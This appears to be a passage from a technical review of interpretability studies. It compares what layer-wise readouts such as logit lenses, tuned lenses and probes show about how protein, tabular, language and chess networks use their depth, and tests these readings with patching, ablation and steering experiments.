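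A second test compared scores from each model's own frozen head with laboratory results in ProteinGym, a benchmark of 217 sets of experiments on how mutations affect proteins. For most of the models, the score for a mutation is the log probability of the new amino acid minus that of the original. The study computed these scores at every layer and correlated their ranking with the measured effects.

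In ESM2 models with fewer than 650 million parameters, the correlation improved fairly steadily with depth. Larger versions reached good results by the middle layers and gained less after that. The two largest ProGen2 models changed little after about the halfway point. ESM3, by contrast, showed almost no improvement over the first 60% of its layers and gained most near the end.

ESM3 accepts a protein's structure as well as its sequence. When researchers gave it only one or the other, the hidden states from the two inputs were very similar over the first 60% of the layers and then diverged. The researchers suggest that the early layers bring the two inputs into a shared form and the later ones do most of the task-specific computation. Alternatively, useful information about mutations may be present earlier, but not in the form that ESM3's sequence head needs until after the divergence. The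 frozen-head curve cannot distinguish between these explanations, but refitting the head on the mutation task at each layer could help.

### Longer chains of reasoning in language models

If a language model uses its depth adaptively, harder questions should need more layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* with short stories about family relations. In a two-step story, Ann might have a son, Ben, who has a sister, Cara. The story would end with "Therefore, Cara is Ann's", and the model would have to continue with "daughter". Longer stories chain up to ten relations. Every answer is a single token, so the model must work it out in one pass through its layers.

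Curth and colleagues generated 100 stories of each length and applied the logit lens at the last position. They chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because they wanted to know how close each state is to giving the answer directly, without predicting what later layers would do. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

In every model, the readout gave high probability to family-relation words from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all story lengths. In the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. The researchers describe this as limited evidence of adaptive depth.

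Accuracy sometimes fell in later layers. On ten-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% in the middle of the network but only 10% at the last layer, where its top token was often a blank to fill in. The researchers suspect this is partly because they did not use the model's chat format. Final accuracy alone would not show that earlier layers favoured the right relation.

Csordás et al. (2025) and Hu et al. (2025) found no sign that language models use more depth for harder problems. Curth et al. think those studies defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens to detect an effect.

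They also looked at how information moves between positions. They changed one relation in a story, then restored the original hidden state at a single layer and position to see whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, information about the changed relation generally reached other positions at earlier layers, which the logit lens at the last position cannot show.

Training on the task made the difference between the two measurements clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways:

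| | LoRA on attention only | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Depth at which family words become readable | about the same as before | much earlier, especially in larger models |
| Accuracy rises later for longer stories | no | yes, especially in larger models |
| Information moves between positions over more layers for longer stories | yes | yes |
| Works on stories of 11–15 steps | yes | worse |
| Keeps general language ability | yes | no |

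In the models trained with LoRA, the restoration experiments show adaptive use of depth, but the logit lens does not. A trajectory from the last position can therefore miss extra computation for harder inputs. The models with all weights trained show adaptive use of depth in both measurements, but they are also the ones that lost their general language ability. They may use more of their depth for the task partly because it no longer serves any other purpose.

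### A sudden choice between answer letters

In multiple-choice questions, the correct letter can appear very abruptly. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from each of four datasets, with four options per question, and ranked only the tokens for the options. Their "hard decision layer" is the one at which the average rank of the model's eventual answer improves most. These are some of the results:

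| Model | Dataset | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | SuperGPQA | 25 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 18 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SuperGPQA | 23 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | CommonsenseQA | 32 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | SuperGPQA | 33 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

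Accuracy stays close to the 25% expected from guessing until it jumps at a particular layer. In Qwen, this jump accounts for nearly all of the final accuracy, and the average rank of the model's final answer on CommonsenseQA improves from 2.42 to 1.01 in one layer. The jump occurs at the same layer after fine-tuning and when the number of options changes.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the layer where a model commits to an answer as a fixed property of that model. This description fits Qwen best. In Llama and Granite, the layer shifts on SuperGPQA, the hardest of the four datasets. On the MMLU-Pro dataset, the average rank of Llama's eventual answer improves only from 2.72 to 1.97 at the chosen layer, so many of its answers settle later. The definition also picks out a layer in any network, even one whose ranks improve gradually, because some step is always the largest.

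Because the experiment used only the frozen head, it cannot show whether the model chooses an answer at layer 25 or already favours one option's content earlier and only converts it into a letter there. The second explanation has some support, since letters and ordinary digits produced a sharper jump than Roman numerals did when the content of the questions was the same. A probe fitted at each layer to predict the model's eventual choice would help test this. If it succeeded well before layer 25, the jump would mostly reflect the conversion into a letter.

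### Models that reuse their layers

The studies so far compare inputs within ordinary networks. Another approach is to change how the network gets its depth. A grown model starts with a few layers and gains more during training by copying existing ones, after which the copies train separately. A looped model applies the same block several times in each pass.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares three language models trained on the same 100 billion tokens:

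| Model | Separate layers | Layer applications per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 36 | 36 |
| Grown, four layers at a time | 36 | 36 |
| Looped: 10 layers, a block of 8 used twice, 10 more layers | 28 | 36 |

The dense model has about 3 billion parameters. Growing saved an estimated 26% of the computation because the network was shallower for part of training. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the grown model did better than the dense one, and its lead increased to around 7 percentage points as the prompt included more worked examples. The looped model also did better than the dense one, but its lead nearly disappeared with eight examples.

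Copying layers also repeated induction heads across depth. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads came from heads that already behaved this way at an early stage of growth. The paper also cites earlier work by Kapl and colleagues in which grown models relied more on their later layers. Two models with the same number of layers can therefore use them differently if they reached that depth in different ways.

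Balef and colleagues took reuse further in a small tabular model. They trained three versions: one with six separate layers, one with a single layer, and one that applies a single layer up to six times. The looped version performed almost identically to the six-layer version with about 20% of the parameters (750,154 compared with 3,717,514), while the single-layer version was clearly worse. Repeating the computation was useful here, but it didn't require separate weights for each round. The looped version took 68.8 hours to train, compared with 62.3 for the six-layer version.

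The looped model's decoder can give a prediction after each pass without separate training, probably because a layer that processes its own output has to keep its input and output in much the same basis. The experiment was small, and the looped model still performed worse than full-size models such as TabPFN-2.5.

### Comparing tabular, protein and language models

In many of these models, the top answer settles before the full distribution does. The final layers' effect on the distribution varies by model. In TabPFN-3, they make the correct class considerably more probable. In almost all of the language models that Curth and colleagues studied, the probability of family words dips in the last layers and entropy rises again. The researchers suggest that these layers may correct overconfidence.

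Useful answers also appear at different depths in TabPFN-3 and the language models, but the readouts are not directly comparable. TabPFN-3's frozen head reaches 80% accuracy at layer 2, helped by the labelled rows and by the stages before the first layer. The language models' heads must pick one word from a large vocabulary, and the relevant words only become likely about two-thirds of the way through. A fair comparison would need refitted heads in both. The evidence for protein models comes mostly from tuned lenses.

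Changes in the hidden states are a poor substitute for any of these readouts. Liu and colleagues reasoned that if layers built up increasingly abstract features, simple tokens should need fewer layers, so their hidden states should stop changing early. Almost no tokens in Pythia-410M behaved this way. This is compatible with the finding that some models answer easier questions at earlier layers, because hidden states can keep changing long after the answers have settled, as they do in TabPFN-3.

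Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 language models and found that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They proposed that most layers reduce error by averaging, which also suggests why harder inputs settle later. If each layer adds a noisy correction, the predicted class will rarely change after the first few layers for an input with a clear answer, but may change at almost any layer for a borderline one. Harder inputs would then have a greater stabilization depth even if every layer did the same kind of work on every input.

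## What a readout can and cannot show about the model's reasoning

A readout shows what a particular tool can extract from a hidden state. Researchers usually want to know how the model arrived at its answer, and it is tempting to infer this from the readouts alone. Four such inferences are common, and each can fail. An intervention, a deliberate change to a hidden state or a layer, can test them:

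| Readout | Tempting conclusion | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Information is readable at a layer | The model uses it | Erase it, or swap it for something else |
| Information is not readable | The layer does not contain it | Copy the whole state into another run |
| The top answer has settled | The later layers are idle | Remove, repeat or reorder those layers |
| Successive layers give different answers | The model reasons in those steps | Change an early step and see whether the later ones follow |

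### Readable, so used

Information can be easy to read from a state without determining the model's answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) fitted a linear probe to a language model's last-layer states from trials where the model had answered wrongly. In one setting, the probe identified the correct answer in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance. Only the head comes after the last layer, and it produced a different answer from these same states.

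When a probe finds a property in a middle layer's hidden state, many later blocks could still use it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) test whether they do by erasing the property. They fit a linear probe for it, remove the direction the probe uses from the hidden state, and repeat with new probes. Then they run the rest of the network on the altered state. Because any removal does some damage, their control removes the same number of random directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the property's importance to the task. The erasure test for the tuned lens uses a similar principle.

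Swapping one value for another is more specific than erasing, because it predicts a particular new answer. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, used such concept swaps on Gemma-3-4B, an open language model with 34 layers. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The Jacobian lens shows "Texas" at two positions in this prompt, at "Dallas" and at the last word. The researchers replaced the state with another one at a single position and layer, and did the same for countries in questions about cities outside the United States. The table shows how often the model then gave the new capital:

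| Position of the swap | US states | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| City | 92% | 98% |
| Last word | at most 8% | at most 22% |

"Texas" can be read out at both the city and the last word, but the model computes the capital from the representation at the city. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the last word makes the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento", so the direction there affects which word the model outputs but is not used to compute the capital.

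Copying whole vectors from a run about Oakland showed that the information moves from "Dallas" to the last word around layer 25. Copies at "Dallas" changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copies at the last word changed it only from layer 25 onwards.

A probe may also do part of the task itself. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked language models how often a letter occurs in a word. The models did little better than chance, but linear probes on the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and that late layers then suppress it.

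However, it used a separate probe for each letter, so no probe had to identify the letter in the question. A state could contain the counts of several letters even if the model never selected one. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was also lower at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. The main evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens. Patching, which Datta and colleagues describe as less precise for this purpose, showed only traces of the effect, most clearly in one attention head of the last layer.

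Probes and interventions can disagree in other ways. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes two cases in models that handle both text and images. In Chameleon-7B, a probe did about equally well at every layer, although some layers mattered more to the output than others. In the part of BAGEL that interprets images, the probe was accurate, but removing its direction, or a larger group of directions, had no selective effect. The paper's explanation is that the information is entangled with the model's general abilities. If so, the model may use the information even when an intervention fails to show it.

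*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split hidden states into separate features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's output. Many features with a large weight predicted the model's behaviour without causing it, while a smaller set did both.

### The product a·b in a tabular model

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, looked for an intermediate result in TabPFNv2. They gave it tables in which the value to predict was

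z = a·b + c

and fitted linear probes for the product a·b at each layer. The probes' R², the share of the variation they explain, rose sharply at layer 6, stayed high in the middle layers and dropped at the last one. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model works through the expression in the usual mathematical order, multiplying first and then adding.

The probes do not establish this order, because a·b equals z − c. The same study found that linear probes could recover both z and c from layer 5. The difference between two linear readouts is also a linear readout, so a probe for a·b can succeed at any layer where z and c are both linearly readable. If a state contains 10 for z and 4 for c, the probe can output 6 even if the network never computed the product separately. A layer where a·b is readable and z is not would be evidence for the proposed order, but in the reported results both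 become readable at about the same depth.

There is more support for the weaker claim that something nonlinear in the network produced the product or the final answer, since a linear probe cannot multiply a by b. But this doesn't show which came first, or whether the model used the product at all.

Gupta and colleagues also found that R² fell when they added hidden layers to the probe, and took this as evidence that the states encode the product linearly. But a probe with hidden layers can approximate a linear one, so R² more likely fell because the deeper probe was harder to fit.

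In a third experiment, Gupta and colleagues used probes to look for the coefficients α and β in tables of the form z = αx + βy. The probes failed when the researchers pooled states from separate tables, but succeeded on one large table with an extra column that identified each row's pair of coefficients. The researchers suspect that the successful probes identified each row's group instead of reading the coefficients, much like the memorization that control tasks measure.

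The study included no interventions and leaves patching and ablation to future work. One possible test is to change the a·b component of a row's state at a layer where z is not yet readable. If the model uses this component to compute z, then with a·b = 6 and c = 4, changing the component to 15 should move the prediction from 10 to 19, and an equally large change in a random direction should not. The test requires a·b to be linearly readable at such a layer. If it isn't, the product could still be present in a form that a linear probe misses.

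### Unreadable, so absent

Zahedi and colleagues found a clear case where the lens could not read information that a state contained. They gave Gemma prompts with five examples, followed by a request for a word's opposite or its French translation. At layer 4, the Jacobian lens ranked the input word only about 200th at the word's own position. Using lens directions to swap the word for another changed the answer as intended in at most 7% of cases. But copying the whole vector from a prompt with the other word succeeded in 80% of cases for opposites and 88% for translations. The vector therefore contained the information needed for the answer, in directions that the lens did not identify.

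The lens averages over many contexts, which probably explains the failure. The name of a country has much the same effect in every context, and the lens ranked countries first or second at their own position from layer 1. The adjective "flat", by contrast, has 24 senses in the dictionary the researchers used, and words with more senses tended to rank worse.

What a readout shows also depends on the lens. At the city's name in the questions about US states, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the state among its top five words from layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. Swapping the state at layer 21 succeeded 92% of the time, so someone using only the logit lens could have concluded that the state was absent at a layer where changing it changes nearly every answer.

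Copying a whole vector is the safest test for missing information, but also the least specific. It transfers everything that differs between the two prompts at that position, so a change in the answer shows that something in the vector matters, but not what.

### Settled answer, so later layers are idle

In TabPFN-3, the top answer has settled by layer 9 for at least 72% of rows, but the hidden states keep changing and the probabilities improve up to the last layer. Removing all the later layers would leave the top answer for these rows unchanged, because the frozen-head readout at layer 9 already gives the final top answer. Removing only some of the later layers might change it.

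Removing one layer at a time can also mislead, because two blocks can each look unnecessary when the answer depends on keeping at least one of them. In the first network of the A and B example, three blocks add 0.5, 1 and 1 to the second number of the state (1, 0), which gives (1, 2.5) and the answer B. Suppose each block adds the same amount whatever state it receives. Removing either the second or the third block gives (1, 1.5), and the answer is still B. Removing both gives (1, 0.5), and the answer changes to A.

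Balef and colleagues skipped single layers in their six tabular models. Skipping an early layer did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late one often did almost none. In TabICL and LimiX-2M, skipping an early layer also did fairly little damage, probably because both models process the table extensively before the first layer.

To see why the models were so robust to skipping a layer, Balef and colleagues applied their retrained decoders to the layers after the skipped one. When a middle or late layer was skipped, performance often dropped just after it and then recovered over the following layers, most clearly in TabPFNv2. This means that the skipped layer had contributed something and that later layers could make up for its absence. Performance generally did not recover when the first layer was skipped.

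Running certain layers twice slightly improved LimiX-16M and the first TabPFN. Balef and colleagues interpret these results as iterative refinement, in which successive layers make similar small corrections. Their small looped model, which matched a six-layer model by reusing a single layer, fits this interpretation.

Gong and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the later layers of TabPFN-3 perform distinct operations in a fixed order. When they replaced its 24 blocks with one of them applied repeatedly, the model predicted less accurately on average, and it did worse on every task tested when 20% of the labels were wrong. The classes also largely stopped clustering in the late layers. The number of directions needed to describe the rows shrinks by a factor of 2.85 in the late layers of the intact model, compared with 1.05 in the repeated version. Shuffling or reversing the blocks had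 a similar effect on the states and reduced performance on most tasks.

The experiments conflict less than the conclusions do:

| | Balef and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | six tabular models, without TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-3 |
| Repetition in a trained model | one layer runs twice, the others stay | one block replaces all the others |
| Effect of repetition | slight improvement for some layers | worse on average |
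| Effect of changing the order | usually worse | worse on most tasks |
| Model trained to reuse a layer | works about as well as six layers | not tested |

Both studies find that order matters, but their repetition experiments are hardly comparable. A middle block of TabPFN-3 learned to process the previous block's output, so if it runs 24 times in a row, it soon receives states unlike any it received in training. Jastrzębski and colleagues had to scale down the updates of a repeated block for a similar reason. The looped model avoids this problem because it processed its own output throughout training.

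Gong and colleagues therefore show that the blocks of TabPFN-3 are not interchangeable, but they do not show that a tabular model needs 24 different blocks. The results from the small looped model also do not establish whether the layers of a large trained network do similar work. The two studies do reach different conclusions about what depth is mainly for. Training a looped version of TabPFN-3 from scratch would be a better test than altering the trained model.

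### A sequence of readouts, so a sequence of steps

When the readout changes from "Texas" to "Austin", the model seems to reason in two steps. At the last word of the prompt, Zahedi and colleagues found that the state appeared before the capital in 92% of the questions about US states. In 77% of the questions about other countries, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier. This suggests that the model finds the capital of a US state in two steps but has memorized a direct link from foreign cities to their capitals.

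The swaps contradict the second half of this account. Replacing the country at the city's position produced the new country's capital in 98% of cases, which should not happen if the model links the city directly to the capital. The model seems to use the country at the city's position, which the readouts at the last word do not cover.

A sequence of readouts can also mislead when every step is real, because the model may compute two steps in parallel, with neither depending on the other. One can test for dependence by changing the first step and checking whether the second changes too. The depth at which each change takes effect is further evidence. In Anthropic's swaps, changing the intermediate concept took effect at an earlier layer than changing the answer.

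The same question arises for reasoning that a model writes out. Zahedi and colleagues gave 400 questions to Gemma, told it to think step by step, and analysed the 258 it answered correctly. They checked whether a lens ranked the final answer first at any layer and position before the written reasoning began. As a control, they ran the same check for a plausible wrong answer.

| Type of question | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Wrong answer |
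|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Two facts | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps in a row | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

For many questions, the answer was readable before the model had written any of the steps that supposedly lead to it. For the ordering puzzles, it was not. The model may need the written steps there, or the lenses may have missed an answer in another form. Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, so the early answer may not influence the text that follows. They propose swapping the early answer in the question to see whether the written reasoning changes, or only the final answer.

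### Right answers that later layers drop

In some sequences a correct answer appears and then disappears, which suggests that the model computed the answer and then discarded it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found an early case of this in language models. They gave the models classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples, and in some prompts they gave every example of a class the same wrong label.

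With correct and incorrect examples, the logit lens gave similar accuracy in the early layers. At a certain depth the two curves separated, and with incorrect examples accuracy then fell. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The researchers also set parts of the network after layer 16 to zero. These are GPT-J's average accuracies on 14 datasets:

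| Version of GPT-J | Incorrect examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| No blocks after layer 16 | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| No attention after layer 16 | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| No feed-forward steps after layer 16 | 38.0% | 65.8% |

The second row is the frozen-head readout at layer 16. The two rows below it show that late attention causes the drop, which the readout could not show. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the drop to heads that look up the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads reduced the gap between correct and incorrect examples by 38.9% on average, so most of the gap has other causes. The effect also varies between models. In GPT-NeoX-20B, removing the blocks after layer 32 gained less than one percentage point.

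Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking and suggest that the model knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one. But consistently swapped labels define a new task, and the middle layers may give the usual answer simply because the examples have not yet affected them.

A later test found a similar pattern but has a problem of its own. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave models eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens favoured "dog" over "cat" for nearly all items at layers 9 to 11, but for none by layer 14.

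Liu concludes that the middle layers encode the correct answer. But the test items were all dogs, so a lens that predicted "dog" for every input would also score 100%. With balanced examples, accuracy likewise started near 100% at these layers and fell to 49%, which makes this bias plausible. Ruling it out would require test items from both classes.

The patching results do not depend on the lens. Liu replaced the attention outputs of five layers with those from a matching prompt that had balanced labels. This restored 89% of the difference in the probability of "dog", which supports the view that attention carries the influence of the examples.

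The mechanism must be broader than the one Halawi and colleagues described. With a mixture of five nonsense labels, there was no single label to copy, but the models still gave 42–67% of their probability to those five labels.

### Learned look-ahead in a chess network

Chess allows a stricter test because a program can check which move is correct. Leela Chess Zero normally combines its network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. It tested whether the network considers future moves within a single pass through its 15 layers or relies only on patterns in the current position.

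The study uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, the third move in the line. If Leela looks ahead, its hidden state should contain information about h4 that affects its choice of the first move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela but not the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing one square's vector at one layer with the corresponding vector from the changed position. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)).

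At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the changed square, lowered them by an average of only 0.55.

The second test removed a connection in one attention head in layer 12, where the first move's target square often draws information from the third move's target square. Setting this attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

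The third test was a probe that predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The probe shows that the future move is readable, and the other two tests show that the network uses information at the relevant squares.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Effects at the fifth move depended strongly on the type of puzzle, and the seventh seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. In positions with two good lines, changing the squares of one line often led the network to choose the other. Probes could also find the opponent's moves, but patching their squares had no clear effect. Cruz thinks the network may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching does not detect.

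### Forgotten chess puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network with the frozen-head readout, which they adapted to the network's unusual normalization. They played the readouts of different layers against each other, using each readout's top-ranked move. A 400-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

| Readout | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
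| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Output (layer 14) | 2268 |

Playing strength hardly improves between layers 5 and 10 and then rises steeply. The middle layers' rankings of the moves are almost uncorrelated with the final ranking, so the readouts do not approach the final answer gradually. In one puzzle the preferred move changed from a simple capture to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the correct knight sacrifice. The readouts alone can't show whether the later preferences depend on the earlier ones, even though the sequence looks like a player considering and rejecting ideas.

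In other puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first, but the output favors a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them using Jenner and colleagues' criteria. They also required the complete network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could continue the winning line even though it failed to start it.

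In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Leela has a second head that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this head gave a higher estimate for the position after the correct move than for the position after the network's move.

The readouts show that some layer ranked the correct move first and the final output did not, but this does not establish that the network had worked the move out. With so many layers, one may rank the right move first by chance, or because it tends to rank checks and captures highly. The wrong output could also mean that look-ahead had failed in these positions.

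Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated all three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The network still gives the correct move some probability, so an intervention that disrupts look-ahead should lower that probability further.

- **Patching:** The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though smaller than in solved puzzles.
- **Removing the connection:** Setting the single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of puzzles, it had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights together.
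- **Probing:** Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

These results make a general failure of look-ahead unlikely, but they do not show that every forgotten solution came from look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues examined the puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. In 29.9% of these puzzles, the move no longer ranked first after they removed the attention weight. In the rest, the network may have used other connections or simpler patterns.

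The next question was what replaces the correct move. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, that move is still on top after the last attention step, so the change usually happens in the very last feed-forward step. To describe what each layer prefers, Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written measures of features such as king safety from an older chess program, Stockfish 8. For each layer they calculated

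preference = Σ p(m) × (value after move m − value before it)

summed over all legal moves, where p(m) is the probability that the readout gives to move m. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, and late layers increasingly favoured the player's own safety.

This is a correlation between depth and style, so the researchers also tested it with an intervention. They calculated the direction in the hidden state that most increases the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, averaged over ordinary positions. They then pushed the state at layer 13 the opposite way, by half the average length of a state. With this steering, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Steering in random directions helped far less.

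The steering result supports the idea that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solutions, but 71.7% is probably an overestimate of how often this happens. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the separate set of puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore lost answers. Bold moves are correct unusually often in puzzles, so any steering towards them will solve some.

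A further check ruled out the training objective as the cause. The network learns to predict which moves Leela's search will favour, so a search that also favoured safe moves in these positions would explain its output. But when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search as in training, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its weight, so the network's output is wrong even as a prediction of the search. The preference for safe moves presumably works well in ordinary games and carries over to these positions.

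How the last layer implements this preference is still unknown. The causal experiments also cover only one network, although forgotten puzzles occur in other versions of Leela. Leaving out the last layer would recover many of the lost solutions, but the network would then play about 600 Elo points worse.
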